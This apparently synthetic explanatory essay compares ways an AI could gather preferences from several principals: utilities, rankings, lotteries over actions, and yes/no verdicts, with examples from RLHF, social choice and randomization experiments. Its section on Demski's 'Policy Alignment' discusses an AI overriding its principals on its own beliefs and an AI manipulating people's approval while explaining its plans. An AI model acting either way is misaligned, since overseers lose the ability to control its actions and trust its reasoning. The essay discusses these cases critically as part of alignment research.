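# Asking the people an AI serves for action distributions instead of utilities

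## What an AI can ask its principals to report

An AI system often acts for several parties at once. A medical chatbot serves the patients who ask it questions, the clinicians who later treat them, and the regulator that allows it on the market. The people and institutions whose wishes the system should serve are its principals, or stakeholders. Their wishes conflict, so the designer has to decide what to ask each principal and how to turn the answers into one way of behaving.

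The textbook plan is to obtain a utility function from each principal, which assigns a number to every outcome, and have the system maximize the sum. The designer can instead collect comparisons between options, as developers of language models usually do. Another option is to ask each principal for a lottery over actions, which assigns each available action a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The designer can also propose lotteries and ask each principal only whether they would accept them. Most of the tools for comparing these plans come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent applications of the theory to AI.

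### Four reports from three principals

Suppose a patient asks a medical assistant whether to change the dose of a prescribed drug. The assistant can Answer the question, Refer the patient to a clinician, or Refuse. It has three principals (patients count as one, and so do clinicians), with these invented preferences:

| Principal | Utility of Answer, Refer, Refuse | Ranking, best first | Reported lottery over Answer, Refer, Refuse |
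|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1, 0.6, 0 | Answer, Refer, Refuse | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Clinicians | 0.6, 1, 0 | Refer, Answer, Refuse | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| Regulator | 0, 0.6, 1 | Refuse, Refer, Answer | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

The designer could ask for any of four things.

- Numerical utilities. These contain cardinal information, which is to say how much better one action is than another. For the patients, going from Refuse to Refer is a gain of 0.6, and going from Refer to Answer is a further gain of 0.4.
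- Comparisons or a full ranking. These contain only ordinal information: which option is better. The patients' ranking would be the same if Refer were worth 0.99 to them, or 0.01.
- A lottery over the actions. The patients' lottery keeps their order and also carries some trace of how strongly they feel. How much it carries depends on how they arrived at it, since a principal that wanted only the highest utility for itself would put all the probability on its favourite action. The lotteries in the table match, after rounding, the softmax rule, under which an action's probability grows exponentially with its utility.
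- A yes or no on a proposed lottery. The designer might propose to Answer 30% of such questions, Refer 60% and Refuse 10%. That lottery is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 to the regulator. If the regulator privately insists on at least 0.5, it says no, and the designer learns nothing beyond the refusal.

Developers already randomize when they send some share of traffic to one version of a system and the rest to another. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives an example in which randomizing resolves a conflict. A cautious version of a chatbot produces a harmful reply on 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. A permissive version has rates of 0.9% and 3%. The safety team tolerates at most 0.5% harmful replies and a customer tolerates at most 10% refusals, so neither version satisfies both. Sending 55% of conversations to the cautious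 version and the rest to the permissive one gives rates of 0.46% and 9.6%, which meet both limits.

Besides the four formats, people can also give demonstrations, written critiques or grades. Grades, which seem like a compromise between rankings and utilities, work only if an A means the same thing to every grader, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out. This problem is worse for numerical utilities.

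### Utilities have no common unit

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. A person who follows it values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up:

U(lottery) = Σ p(a) · u(a)

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). If the person prefers lottery A to B and B to C, they find some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the person prefers (independence).

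Continuity also makes utility measurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller whose worst destination, Amsterdam, has a utility of 0 and whose best, Cardiff, has a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is found from the gamble between those two that the traveller likes exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Likewise, the patients' 0.6 for Refer means they are indifferent between Refer for certain and a 60% chance of Answer with a 40% chance of Refuse.

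The 0 and the 1 in this procedure are arbitrary. If the patients had started from 1 for Refuse and 5 for Answer, Refer would have been 3.4, and the new numbers would predict the same choices. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b.

This freedom is harmless when the numbers describe one principal, but it can change the result when the designer adds up several principals' numbers. With the utilities in the table, Answer totals 1.6, Refer 2.2 and Refuse 1.0, so the assistant refers the patient. If the designer multiplies the patients' numbers by three, they become 3, 1.8 and 0. The patients would still make every choice they made before, but Answer now totals 3.6 and Refer 3.4, so Answer wins. It wins whenever the multiplier is above 2.5. If the designer instead multiplies only the regulator's numbers by more than 4, Refuse wins. Each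 of the three actions is best under some choice of units, and the reports give no reason to prefer one choice over another.

Only the unit causes this, because moving a principal's zero point adds the same amount to all three totals and leaves the winner unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general requirement that a sum of utilities is meaningful only if a gain of one unit means the same for every person, though their zero points may differ.

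Learning utilities from behaviour does not make them comparable between people. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers an AI that watches each person act and infers a reward function, the version of utility that machine learning uses for step-by-step decisions. Doubling one person's rewards can change which behaviour maximizes the sum of everyone's rewards, but that person would act the same way under either version, so the AI cannot learn which one to use by watching.

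A well-known argument for adding utilities anyway comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that if every person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the collective decision-maker does too, and it prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers in AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act in line with human values, often appeal to this theorem, and that it also requires everyone to share the same beliefs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and tripling the patients' scale has the same effect as tripling their weight. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because he thought an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone, but equal weights still presuppose that everyone's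 utilities are measured in a common unit.

A designer can always impose a unit, as the table implicitly does by giving every principal's worst action 0 and best action 1. This convention prevents principals from gaining by reporting bigger numbers, but it has a moral drawback, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with food. If everyone's best option counts as 1, a modest eater content with a cheap diet and a gourmet satisfied only by caviar are equally well off when each gets what they want, and it is not obvious that this is fair. In the medical case, the convention treats the regulator's worst outcome as exactly as bad as the patients' worst outcome, which may be true but is not something the principals reported.

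### Policies, KL divergence and learning from feedback

A lottery covers a single situation, while a policy gives a lottery over actions for every situation. In the usual notation, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next response. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given situation. A soft policy gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for better actions. Each lottery in the table could be a soft policy's entry for questions about doses. The full policy would also have entries for headaches, chest pain, and so on.

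To compare two lotteries, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence is zero if the lotteries are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the patients' lottery from the clinicians' is 0.21 and from the regulator's 0.90, which fits the impression that the patients are closer to the clinicians than to the regulator. KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) can differ. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if q gives zero probability to an action that p gives positive probability, so if the regulator had reported zero for Answer, the divergence of the patients' lottery from the regulator's would be infinite.

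Both ideas appear in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for training language models on people's reports. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that scores responses, so that the difference between two scores predicts the annotators' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ is 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). Training then adjusts the model's policy π to raise the average score minus a penalty of (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base), where π_base is the model's policy before this stage. The penalty keeps π close to π_base, and a larger β weakens the penalty.

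RLHF therefore turns comparisons into a number for every response, but when annotators disagree, these numbers do not measure anyone's utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the fitted scores rank responses by the Borda count, a classical voting rule. A response ranks higher the more likely a random annotator is to prefer it to a random alternative. On the rankings in the table, this rule selects Refer, which two of the three principals prefer to Answer and two of the three prefer to Refuse. Tripling the patients' scale does not change the result, because rankings contain no information about scale.

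AI developers also have ways of handling conflict that involve no adding or voting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which explains the company's public rules for how its models should behave, describes a Chain of Command. Instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users each have a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when they conflict. A small set of hard rules sits at the top, above a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. If the regulator's wish were a hard rule, the medical assistant would refuse however much the patients minded. An order of authority avoids the problem of units, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between principals with equal standing, as patients and clinicians arguably have.

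### Reasons to ask for something other than utilities

The problem of units is one reason to ask principals for lotteries over actions instead of utilities. A reported lottery has no free unit because its probabilities add up to 1 whoever reports them, so the patients cannot triple theirs. Every principal gets the same amount of probability to distribute, which fixes their influence by convention but does not show how much the patients care compared with the regulator. The convention is at least explicit, and it does not require anyone to claim that one principal's gain is worth 2.5 times another's.

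Teh and Goldberg observe that a principal's yes-or-no answers stay the same if their scores and minimum standard are all multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same number is added to all of them. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, look for a lottery that every principal accepts, which requires no comparison between principals. When no such lottery exists, a comparison is needed again. In the chatbot example, if a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most about 58%, so the two limits can't both be met. Comparing the principals' shortfalls requires a common scale, and the one Teh and Goldberg use, distance between lotteries, is also a convention.

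Some reports also take more effort to give than others. Halpern and colleagues write that people are far better at recognizing acceptable behaviour than at specifying it formally, and they present this as the main motive for learning from human judgments. Choo and colleagues apply the same point to institutions, where a compliance team judges whether a proposed deployment is acceptable and does not have to supply a complete utility function. This is plausible, but they argue it from how approval processes work and do not measure anyone's effort. The argument also favours some alternatives to utilities more than others. A lottery over three actions is about as easy to write down as three utilities, but a lottery over three hundred actions is hard to write down. A single yes or no is easy to give, but a designer may need many from each principal to locate the boundary between what that principal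 accepts and rejects.

Principals may also know their standards but prefer not to disclose them. Teh and Goldberg mention customers who will not share their test data and safety teams whose thresholds are confidential. They add that a regulator's requirements may exist only as legal text, without a numerical threshold. Customers, safety teams and regulators can all still test a concrete proposal and give a verdict. This keeps their standards only partly private, because the designer can work out where the boundary lies from enough verdicts.

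The deepest objection is that the utilities may not exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences, often at the moment of choice, from reasons and values that do not always reduce to one scale. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. They cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete in this way. They add that preferences change through learning, reflection or adaptation to circumstances, so a function recorded today may misdescribe the same person next year.

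Decision theorists are divided on how much this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that rationality does not require a person to have a view on every pair of options. Most also hold that it should be possible to extend the views a person does have into a complete and consistent ordering. If that is right, a utility function is usually one of many permissible ways to complete the person's values, and a designer who asks for "the" utilities forces the principal to pick one.

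It is less clear that the alternative formats avoid this problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same complaint about comparisons, because the usual data for aligning AI systems require annotators to choose between two options without letting them answer that the options are incomparable. A principal can express hesitation in a lottery by splitting the probability. But an even split could mean that the actions are equally good, that the principal cannot compare them, or that it does not yet know their effects, and a designer might want the AI to behave differently in each case. A yes-or-no format does not let a principal answer "undecided" unless someone adds that option.

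Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as that of a good assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate those standards. They do not propose collecting lotteries. Their critique supports the view that summed utilities are a poor target, and most of it applies to any scheme that treats a principal's stated preferences as final.

### What utilities do better

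The theoretical case for utilities is that they contain more usable information than rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can have all of five modest properties: it accepts any set of rankings, produces a consistent collective ordering, respects unanimous preferences, decides between two options without regard to how people rank the others, and has no dictator. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with cardinal utilities does not remove the impossibility as long as utilities are not comparable between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common unit does remove it and allows rules such as adding utilities. So for the collective decision, utilities are worth collecting mainly if someone can justify a common unit.

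The designer can rule out some actions without comparing one principal with another. Suppose an engineer proposes a fourth action, Verify, in which the assistant answers only patients who pass an identity check, which half of them fail. If the principals care only about whether a patient ends up with an answer or a refusal, Verify is an even gamble between Answer and Refuse. It is worth 0.5 to the patients, 0.3 to the clinicians and 0.5 to the regulator, while Refer is worth 0.6, 1 and 0.6. All three prefer Refer, so the designer can discard Verify without asking anyone a new question. The rankings in the table are not enough to show this, because they put Refer in the middle for both the patients and the regulator, and a middle option can be better or worse than an even gamble between the extremes.

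Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize utility and reward functions but concede that they are compact and can extend to new options in this way. A long list of comparisons, or a probability distribution over comparisons, takes up far more space and gives little guidance in a situation that nobody has considered. Their remark concerns comparisons between whole courses of events, but lotteries over actions have a similar weakness. The patients' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 don't include a probability for Verify. The designer must either ask the patients again or infer their utilities from the lottery, which requires an assumption about how the patients turned utilities into probabilities.

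## What a reported lottery says about preferences

The most common assumption about how a principal turns utilities into probabilities is the softmax rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to exp(β times its utility). When the sharpness β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the lottery concentrates on the best action. If a principal follows this rule, the designer can infer the utilities from the lottery, apart from their unit. Experiments on how people randomize only partially support the rule.

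### From utilities to a lottery and back

Softmax solves an optimization problem. Suppose a principal wants high expected utility but also wants to spread the probability around. The usual measure of spread is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) · log p(a), which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The principal chooses the lottery p that maximizes

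Σ p(a) · u(a) + (1/β) · H(p)

Let Z be the sum of exp(β · u(a)) over all actions, and let s be the softmax lottery, so that s(a) = exp(β · u(a)) / Z. Taking logarithms gives β · u(a) = log s(a) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/β) · [ log Z − KL(p ‖ s) ]

Z does not depend on p, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only if p is the softmax lottery s.

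The patients' utilities for Answer, Refer and Refuse were 1, 0.6 and 0. With β = 1.8, the exponentials of β times each utility are 6.05, 2.94 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 9.99, gives about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10, which round to the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the patients reported.

Solving the same equation for utility gives the inverse rule:

u(a) = (1/β) · log p(a) + constant

The unknown constant doesn't affect comparisons between actions, but an unknown β does. From the patients' rounded lottery, a designer would conclude that Answer is worth 1.0 more than Refuse if β is 1.8, 2.0 more if β is 0.9, and only 0.2 more if β is 9. The designer therefore can't tell whether the patients have strong preferences and a low β or weak preferences and a high β. Only the relative sizes of the gaps are independent of β. For example, the gap between Refuse and Refer is always log 3 / log 6, or 61%, of the gap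 between Refuse and Answer. A softmax lottery thus contains the same information as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. When a designer combines several lotteries, differences in β give some lotteries more weight than others without the designer being able to see it.

Small probabilities have a large effect on the result. If the patients had reported 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, the inferred gap between Answer and Refuse would grow from 1.0 to 1.4. A hurried respondent could produce that change by rounding. A reported zero implies that the action is infinitely bad.

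The result also depends on how the designer divides the actions. Suppose the designer splits Refer into referral by phone and referral by email, which the patients like equally. Under softmax, each channel gets the weight that Refer had, so the total probability of a referral rises from 29% to 46%. Patients might more naturally keep 30% for referrals and give each channel 15%. The inverse rule would then give a referral a value of 0.23 instead of 0.61, although nothing about referrals has changed.

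A reference policy solves this problem. The principal maximizes expected utility minus (1/β) · KL(p ‖ ref), where ref is some starting lottery, and the best p is proportional to ref(a) · exp(β · u(a)). The inverse rule becomes

u(a) = (1/β) · log( p(a) / ref(a) ) + constant

If the reference lottery gives each channel half of what it gave Refer, the split has no effect on the inferred utilities. But the designer has to know which reference the principal had in mind. Suppose the current assistant answers 80% of dose questions, refers 15% and refuses 5%, and the patients report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as a correction to that. They have cut Answer by a quarter and doubled both Refer and Refuse. Relative to this reference, the lottery implies that they like Refer and Refuse equally and Answer least, whereas on its own it implies that they like Answer most.

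Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the same objective, with the reward model's score as the utility and the model's earlier policy as the reference. Direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, uses the inverse rule to skip the reward model. Developers substitute (1/β) · log(π / π_base) for each response's score in the Bradley–Terry formula for annotators' choices. The constant is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and developers can fit the policy π directly to the comparisons. The trained model is a lottery over responses, and anyone with its probabilities and the earlier model's can compute the scores.

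### Wanted spread or unwanted noise

Economists usually derive softmax from a random utility model. Each time a person chooses, the model adds a random amount to each option's utility, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a bell-like Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, the choice frequencies are exactly softmax. At β = 1.8, the random amounts have a standard deviation of about 0.71, which is large when the utilities of the patients' best and worst actions differ by only 1. The random amounts could represent moods, lapses of attention or mistakes.

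The two derivations produce the same lottery but lead to opposite advice. If the patients value the spread itself, the assistant should sample from their lottery. If the spread comes from noise, the assistant should always choose their most probable action, answering, which gives them an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.78 from sampling.

The spread can also be read as the observer's uncertainty, using maximum entropy. An observer who knows only the average utility a person achieves, and wants to assume nothing more, should model that person with the most spread-out lottery that has this average. That lottery is again softmax, but its spread implies nothing about what the person wants.

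Changing the menu can sometimes distinguish deliberate mixing from noise. In any random utility model, adding an option never makes an existing option more likely, a property called regularity. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2019) shows that its model of deliberate randomization necessarily violates regularity, because options can complement each other in a mixture. If offering the identity check made patients put more probability on Refer, neither random utility nor softmax could explain it, since both satisfy regularity.

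### Reasons for a 60/40 report

Expected utility theory gives a principal no reason to want a mixture, because an average can never beat the better of its ingredients. A principal who follows the theory and states what it wants would report 60/40 only if the two actions were tied. Other principals might report 60/40 for several reasons:

| Why the principal reports 60/40 | What would serve the principal |
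|---|---|
| Near-indifference | Either action |
| Uncertainty about the facts | Finding out, then taking the action that fits the facts |
| A hedge against a bad result | The mixture itself |
| A fair split between people | Shares of 60% and 40% over many cases |
| Changing moods | The action the principal favours on reflection |
| Error | A second request for the report |

A reported lottery can express uncertainty about the facts or a wish for a fair split, and these call for opposite behaviour. Suppose the clinicians report 60% Answer and 40% Refer because 60% of patients who ask about doses have healthy kidneys. They want the assistant to answer those patients and refer the rest. An assistant that samples 60/40 without checking will do the wrong thing in 48% of cases, which is worse than always answering (40%) and much worse than asking about the patient's kidneys. Now suppose a hospital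 reports 60/40 between two clinics because one has 60% of the free appointments. The assistant should sample, because looking for a deciding fact about each patient, or always choosing the larger clinic, would fail to match patients to the free appointments. Both reports contain the same numbers, so the designer has to ask for the reason as well.

### Probabilities as forecasts

Econometricians can treat reported probabilities as people's forecasts of their own choices. Surveys often describe an imaginary choice and ask people which option they would take. The economist Charles Manski pointed out that these descriptions leave out things people would know when actually choosing, so a respondent who must name one option has to guess at them. He proposed asking for the percent chance of choosing each option instead. If a respondent gives one option a 60% chance, the remaining 40% reflects uncertainty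 about facts they expect to learn before choosing.

Asher Blass, Saul Lach and Manski applied this method in 2010 to electricity customers in Israel. Respondents saw scenarios that varied in price and reliability of supply, and gave the probability that they would choose each option. Under the softmax version of random utility, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities equals the difference in utility times β, so they could estimate preferences from the answers by regression. Answers of 0% or 100% would make the logarithm infinite, so they used median regression, which is not very sensitive to extreme values.

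Including the price also removes the need to know β. Suppose a household gives a 73% chance of choosing the more reliable supply when prices are equal, and a 50% chance when it costs 20 shekels more per month. The extra reliability is worth 20 shekels a month to this household whatever its β, because both probabilities depend on β in the same way. The principals of an AI system could likewise report lotteries over actions with known drawbacks, such as minutes of waiting. That would express each principal's utilities in minutes, but a minute may matter more to one principal than to another.

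An AI also shouldn't act out a person's forecast of their own behaviour. A patient who gives a 30% chance of forgetting tomorrow's evening dose does not want a reminder service to forget it 30% of the time. A clinician who would refer a patient because the records are out of reach may want an assistant with access to them to answer instead. The forecast reflects the principal's weaknesses and limited information, while what the principal wants the AI to do should allow for the AI's different abilities and flaws. Asking what share of dose questions the assistant should answer is therefore asking for a wish, while asking what the principal would do in its place is asking for a forecast.

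### Why people randomize

Experimental economists still disagree about whether people want the mixtures they produce. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, choose between pairs of money lotteries. In one part, the same question came up several times, far apart and without warning. In another, each question came up three times in a row, and the students knew it would. They were paid for one randomly chosen round from these two parts, so they had no reason to build a varied portfolio.

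When the repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of subjects changed their answer at least once, and 71% did when the repetitions came in a row. A change of mood or a failure of memory could hardly explain switching within seconds. Almost all the switching happened on hard questions, such as choosing between a lottery with a 3/4 chance of 38 tokens and a 1/4 chance of 77, and one with an even chance of 16 or 94. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. On some questions subjects could also pay one token to have a computerized coin flip decide, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire, most of those who had switched during the consecutive repetitions said they did it deliberately, often to hedge. Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that most of the inconsistency was deliberate, but they acknowledged that the test is not decisive if new noise can arise at every repetition.

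*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion. It points out that the expected values were at most 7.25 tokens apart in the hard questions and at least 15 apart in the easy ones, so "hard" may just mean close to indifference, where noise alone would produce the most switching. In the paper's own experiment, 103 participants in Zurich chose four times between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs. Later they could choose an urn with any mix of four balls to decide between the same two lotteries. Both switching and explicit mixing were more common the closer a pair was to indifference, as softmax predicts. But participants chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, and the mix matched their earlier choice frequencies in only 15% of them. If they had made each of their four choices at random with the urn's probabilities, about 41% would have matched.

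An AI designer therefore can't assume that the lottery a person reports when asked will match the observed frequencies of their choices. The same person may choose Refer in one case out of four but give it a probability of one half when asked for a lottery.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested requested lotteries more directly, with 900 people recruited online. In the main version, participants used a slider to build their preferred mixture of two money lotteries. Later they chose between some of their own mixtures and one of the two lotteries in each. Someone who wanted a 70/30 mixture should keep it when offered the lottery they had weighted at 70%, whereas someone with a noisy preference should lean towards that lottery, because the higher weight suggests that they probably prefer it. About half of the answers in the first part put all the weight on one lottery. When participants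 had given weight to both, 76% of the later answers fitted noisy preference and 15% fitted wanting the mixture. The share that fitted wanting the mixture rose to 24% when Adeney told participants that they would see their mixtures again.

Adeney concludes that a policymaker may do better to give people the option they weighted most heavily than the mixture they built. However, the 76% is weaker evidence for noise than it appears, because a wide range of answers count as noisy preference in the test, and random answers in the second part would have fitted it 69% of the time. The evidence that participants did not want the mixture is stronger, at least among those who had no reminder, because random answers would have fitted a preference for the mixture 18% of the time.

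Noise alone does not easily explain other findings. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the switching and found that difficulty did not explain it. Subjects randomized more when prominent features of the two lotteries, such as the chances of extreme results, favored different choices. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), most subjects chose to randomize in most questions when they could do so directly. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that, when choosing between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing, subjects on average wanted to randomize at every sure amount from $5.30 to $12. Near-indifference does not easily explain a range that wide.

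Their survey also describes an experiment closer to the situation of a principal whose AI will affect other people. Subjects could take €7.50 for themselves, take €5 and give another person €5, or let a coin decide. About a third chose the coin, but only 6% did when the options were money or a mug for themselves. People may therefore randomize deliberately more often when they face a moral conflict than when they choose between money lotteries, as in most of these studies. None of these experiments asked people for lotteries over what an AI should do.

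### Preferences and irrationality

Even unlimited data on a person's behaviour would not be enough to determine what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

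The patients' lottery is consistent with opposite preferences. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 with β = 1.8 produce it, and so do utilities of −1, −0.6 and 0 with β = −1.8. In the second case, the patients like Refuse best but give the highest probability to the option they like least. An AI that picks the wrong explanation will pursue the opposite of what they want.

Scientists normally resolve such puzzles by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and find that two absurd explanations are about as short as any that fits. In one, the planner ignores rewards and reproduces the observed behaviour, and the reward is zero for everything. In the other, whatever the person does earns a reward of 1, which makes every mistake a perfect choice. Reversing the signs of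 a sensible planner and its reward function adds almost nothing to the length. They argue that a realistic explanation has to be longer because it must specify biases in detail. For example, in one experiment irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is a conjecture with informal support, while the results about absurd explanations are proved. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest.

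Armstrong and Mindermann still think it may be possible to infer preferences. They note that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and propose building a minimal set of them into the AI. One approach they consider promising starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjusts it to fit systematic errors.

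The instructions for reporting a lottery supply some of these assumptions. If the designer asks principals to give more probability to actions they prefer, and the principals understand and answer sincerely, β must be positive. Sincerity is itself a normative assumption, though elections and surveys rely on it too. Sincere principals can still make ordinary errors, such as a patient misunderstanding what "refer" involves.

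### Serving the policy instead of the utility

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responds to the problem differently in *Policy Alignment* (2018). If utilities are so hard to extract, an AI could try to do what the person would want it to do, without separating that wish into parts. Demski makes the case even for a perfectly rational person. Let P be the person's own probabilities and U the person's utilities over possible worlds w. In a state of information e, the AI should take the action a that maximizes

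Σ P(w | the AI takes a when in state e) · U(w)

The usual plan for learning values would keep U and replace P with the AI's own beliefs. Demski objects that U and P may not be separable. A regulator that wants the assistant to refuse might think serious harm is likely and moderately bad, or unlikely and terrible, and its choices could be the same either way. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that, under a general theory of rational choice, different combinations of probabilities and utilities can represent the same preferences. The sum above gives the same ranking of actions under all of them.

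The two approaches differ when the AI and the humans disagree about facts. Demski imagines a plan that the AI expects to go well and the humans expect to go badly, with no time to test who is right. An AI that maximizes human utility according to its own beliefs carries out the plan, while one that follows the humans' wishes does not.

Several commenters under the essay think this gives up too much. One argues that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how should buy the ticket, even though its owner, unaware that it knows them, would object. Demski answers that an owner who trusts the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets would approve a policy of buying in such cases, and an owner who doesn't trust them has no reason to want the purchase. This answer works only to the extent that the owner's trust matches the AI's actual reliability.

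The same commenter worries that such an AI could not do better than the people it copies. If it instead explains its plans until people approve, it can manipulate its own target. Demski replies that people can approve of methods as well as single actions. Someone who trusts a planning program can want the AI to use the program's answers, even if they couldn't find those answers themselves. Demski concedes that people may trust the wrong program. According to the essay, real people's beliefs are also partly incoherent, so the AI must still decide which beliefs to treat as errors. That brings back some of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

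Lotteries over the AI's own actions fit Demski's proposal, because principals can report them without stating beliefs or utilities. But these lotteries also reflect the principals' factual mistakes. If the clinicians favour Refer because they wrongly believe that the assistant often miscalculates doses, an assistant that follows their lottery will keep referring patients it could safely answer. Another commenter suggests a compromise in which the AI maximizes human utility using its own beliefs, but asks for clarification when the result departs too far from what people would approve. For the medical assistant, the designer could infer the clinicians' utilities from their lottery, compute the best action from current evidence on the assistant's accuracy, and consult the clinicians again if they gave that action little probability.

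## What is lost when only rankings are collected

Most developers of language models collect comparisons that don't directly show how much better one response is than another. An AI trained on them can therefore side with a majority that barely cares against a minority that cares a great deal.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. With invented numbers, the case might look like this:

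| Students | Share of customers | Utility if the assistant mentions the grant | Utility if it leaves the grant out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Low-income | 20% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Mentioning the grant gives students an average utility of 0.58 and leaving it out gives 0.46, but 80% of students prefer to leave it out. If the low-income students had gained 0.05 from the mention instead of 0.80, no one's preference would have changed, but leaving the grant out would have been the better choice. The company can't use the rankings to tell these two situations apart.

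These averages require a common unit of utility, and without one the loss is undefined. Researchers who study the loss usually set the unit by convention, for example by scaling each person's utilities to add up to 1.

### Distortion

The standard measure of the loss is distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total utility and the total that a rule achieves when it sees only limited information. If W(x) is the sum of everyone's utilities for option x, then the distortion of a rule f is

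distortion(f) = the largest possible value of [ W(best option) / W(option chosen by f) ]

where the utilities can be anything that the convention allows. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) starts with an example with two options, a and b. Half the group prefers a and half prefers b, so a rule that uses only rankings has no basis for favoring either and may choose a. But the people who prefer a might value both options at about 1/2, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. In a group of n people, a is then worth about n/4 in total and b about 3n/4, so the rule has chosen an option with about a third of the value of the other.

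The loss can grow quickly with the number of options, m. Plurality picks the option that the most people rank first, so the winner is the favourite of at least n/m of the n people. Each person's utilities add up to 1, so these people each value the winner at 1/m or more. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², while no option's total can exceed n, so plurality loses at most a factor of m², or 100 with ten options. No rule that always picks the same option from the same rankings has a guarantee that grows more slowly than m².

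The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it, doesn't guarantee that the winner has any value to the group. Suppose half the group ranks four options A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them D, B, C, A. B wins with an average of 2 points per person, against 1.5 each for A and D. If everyone values only their first choice, B is worth nothing to anyone.

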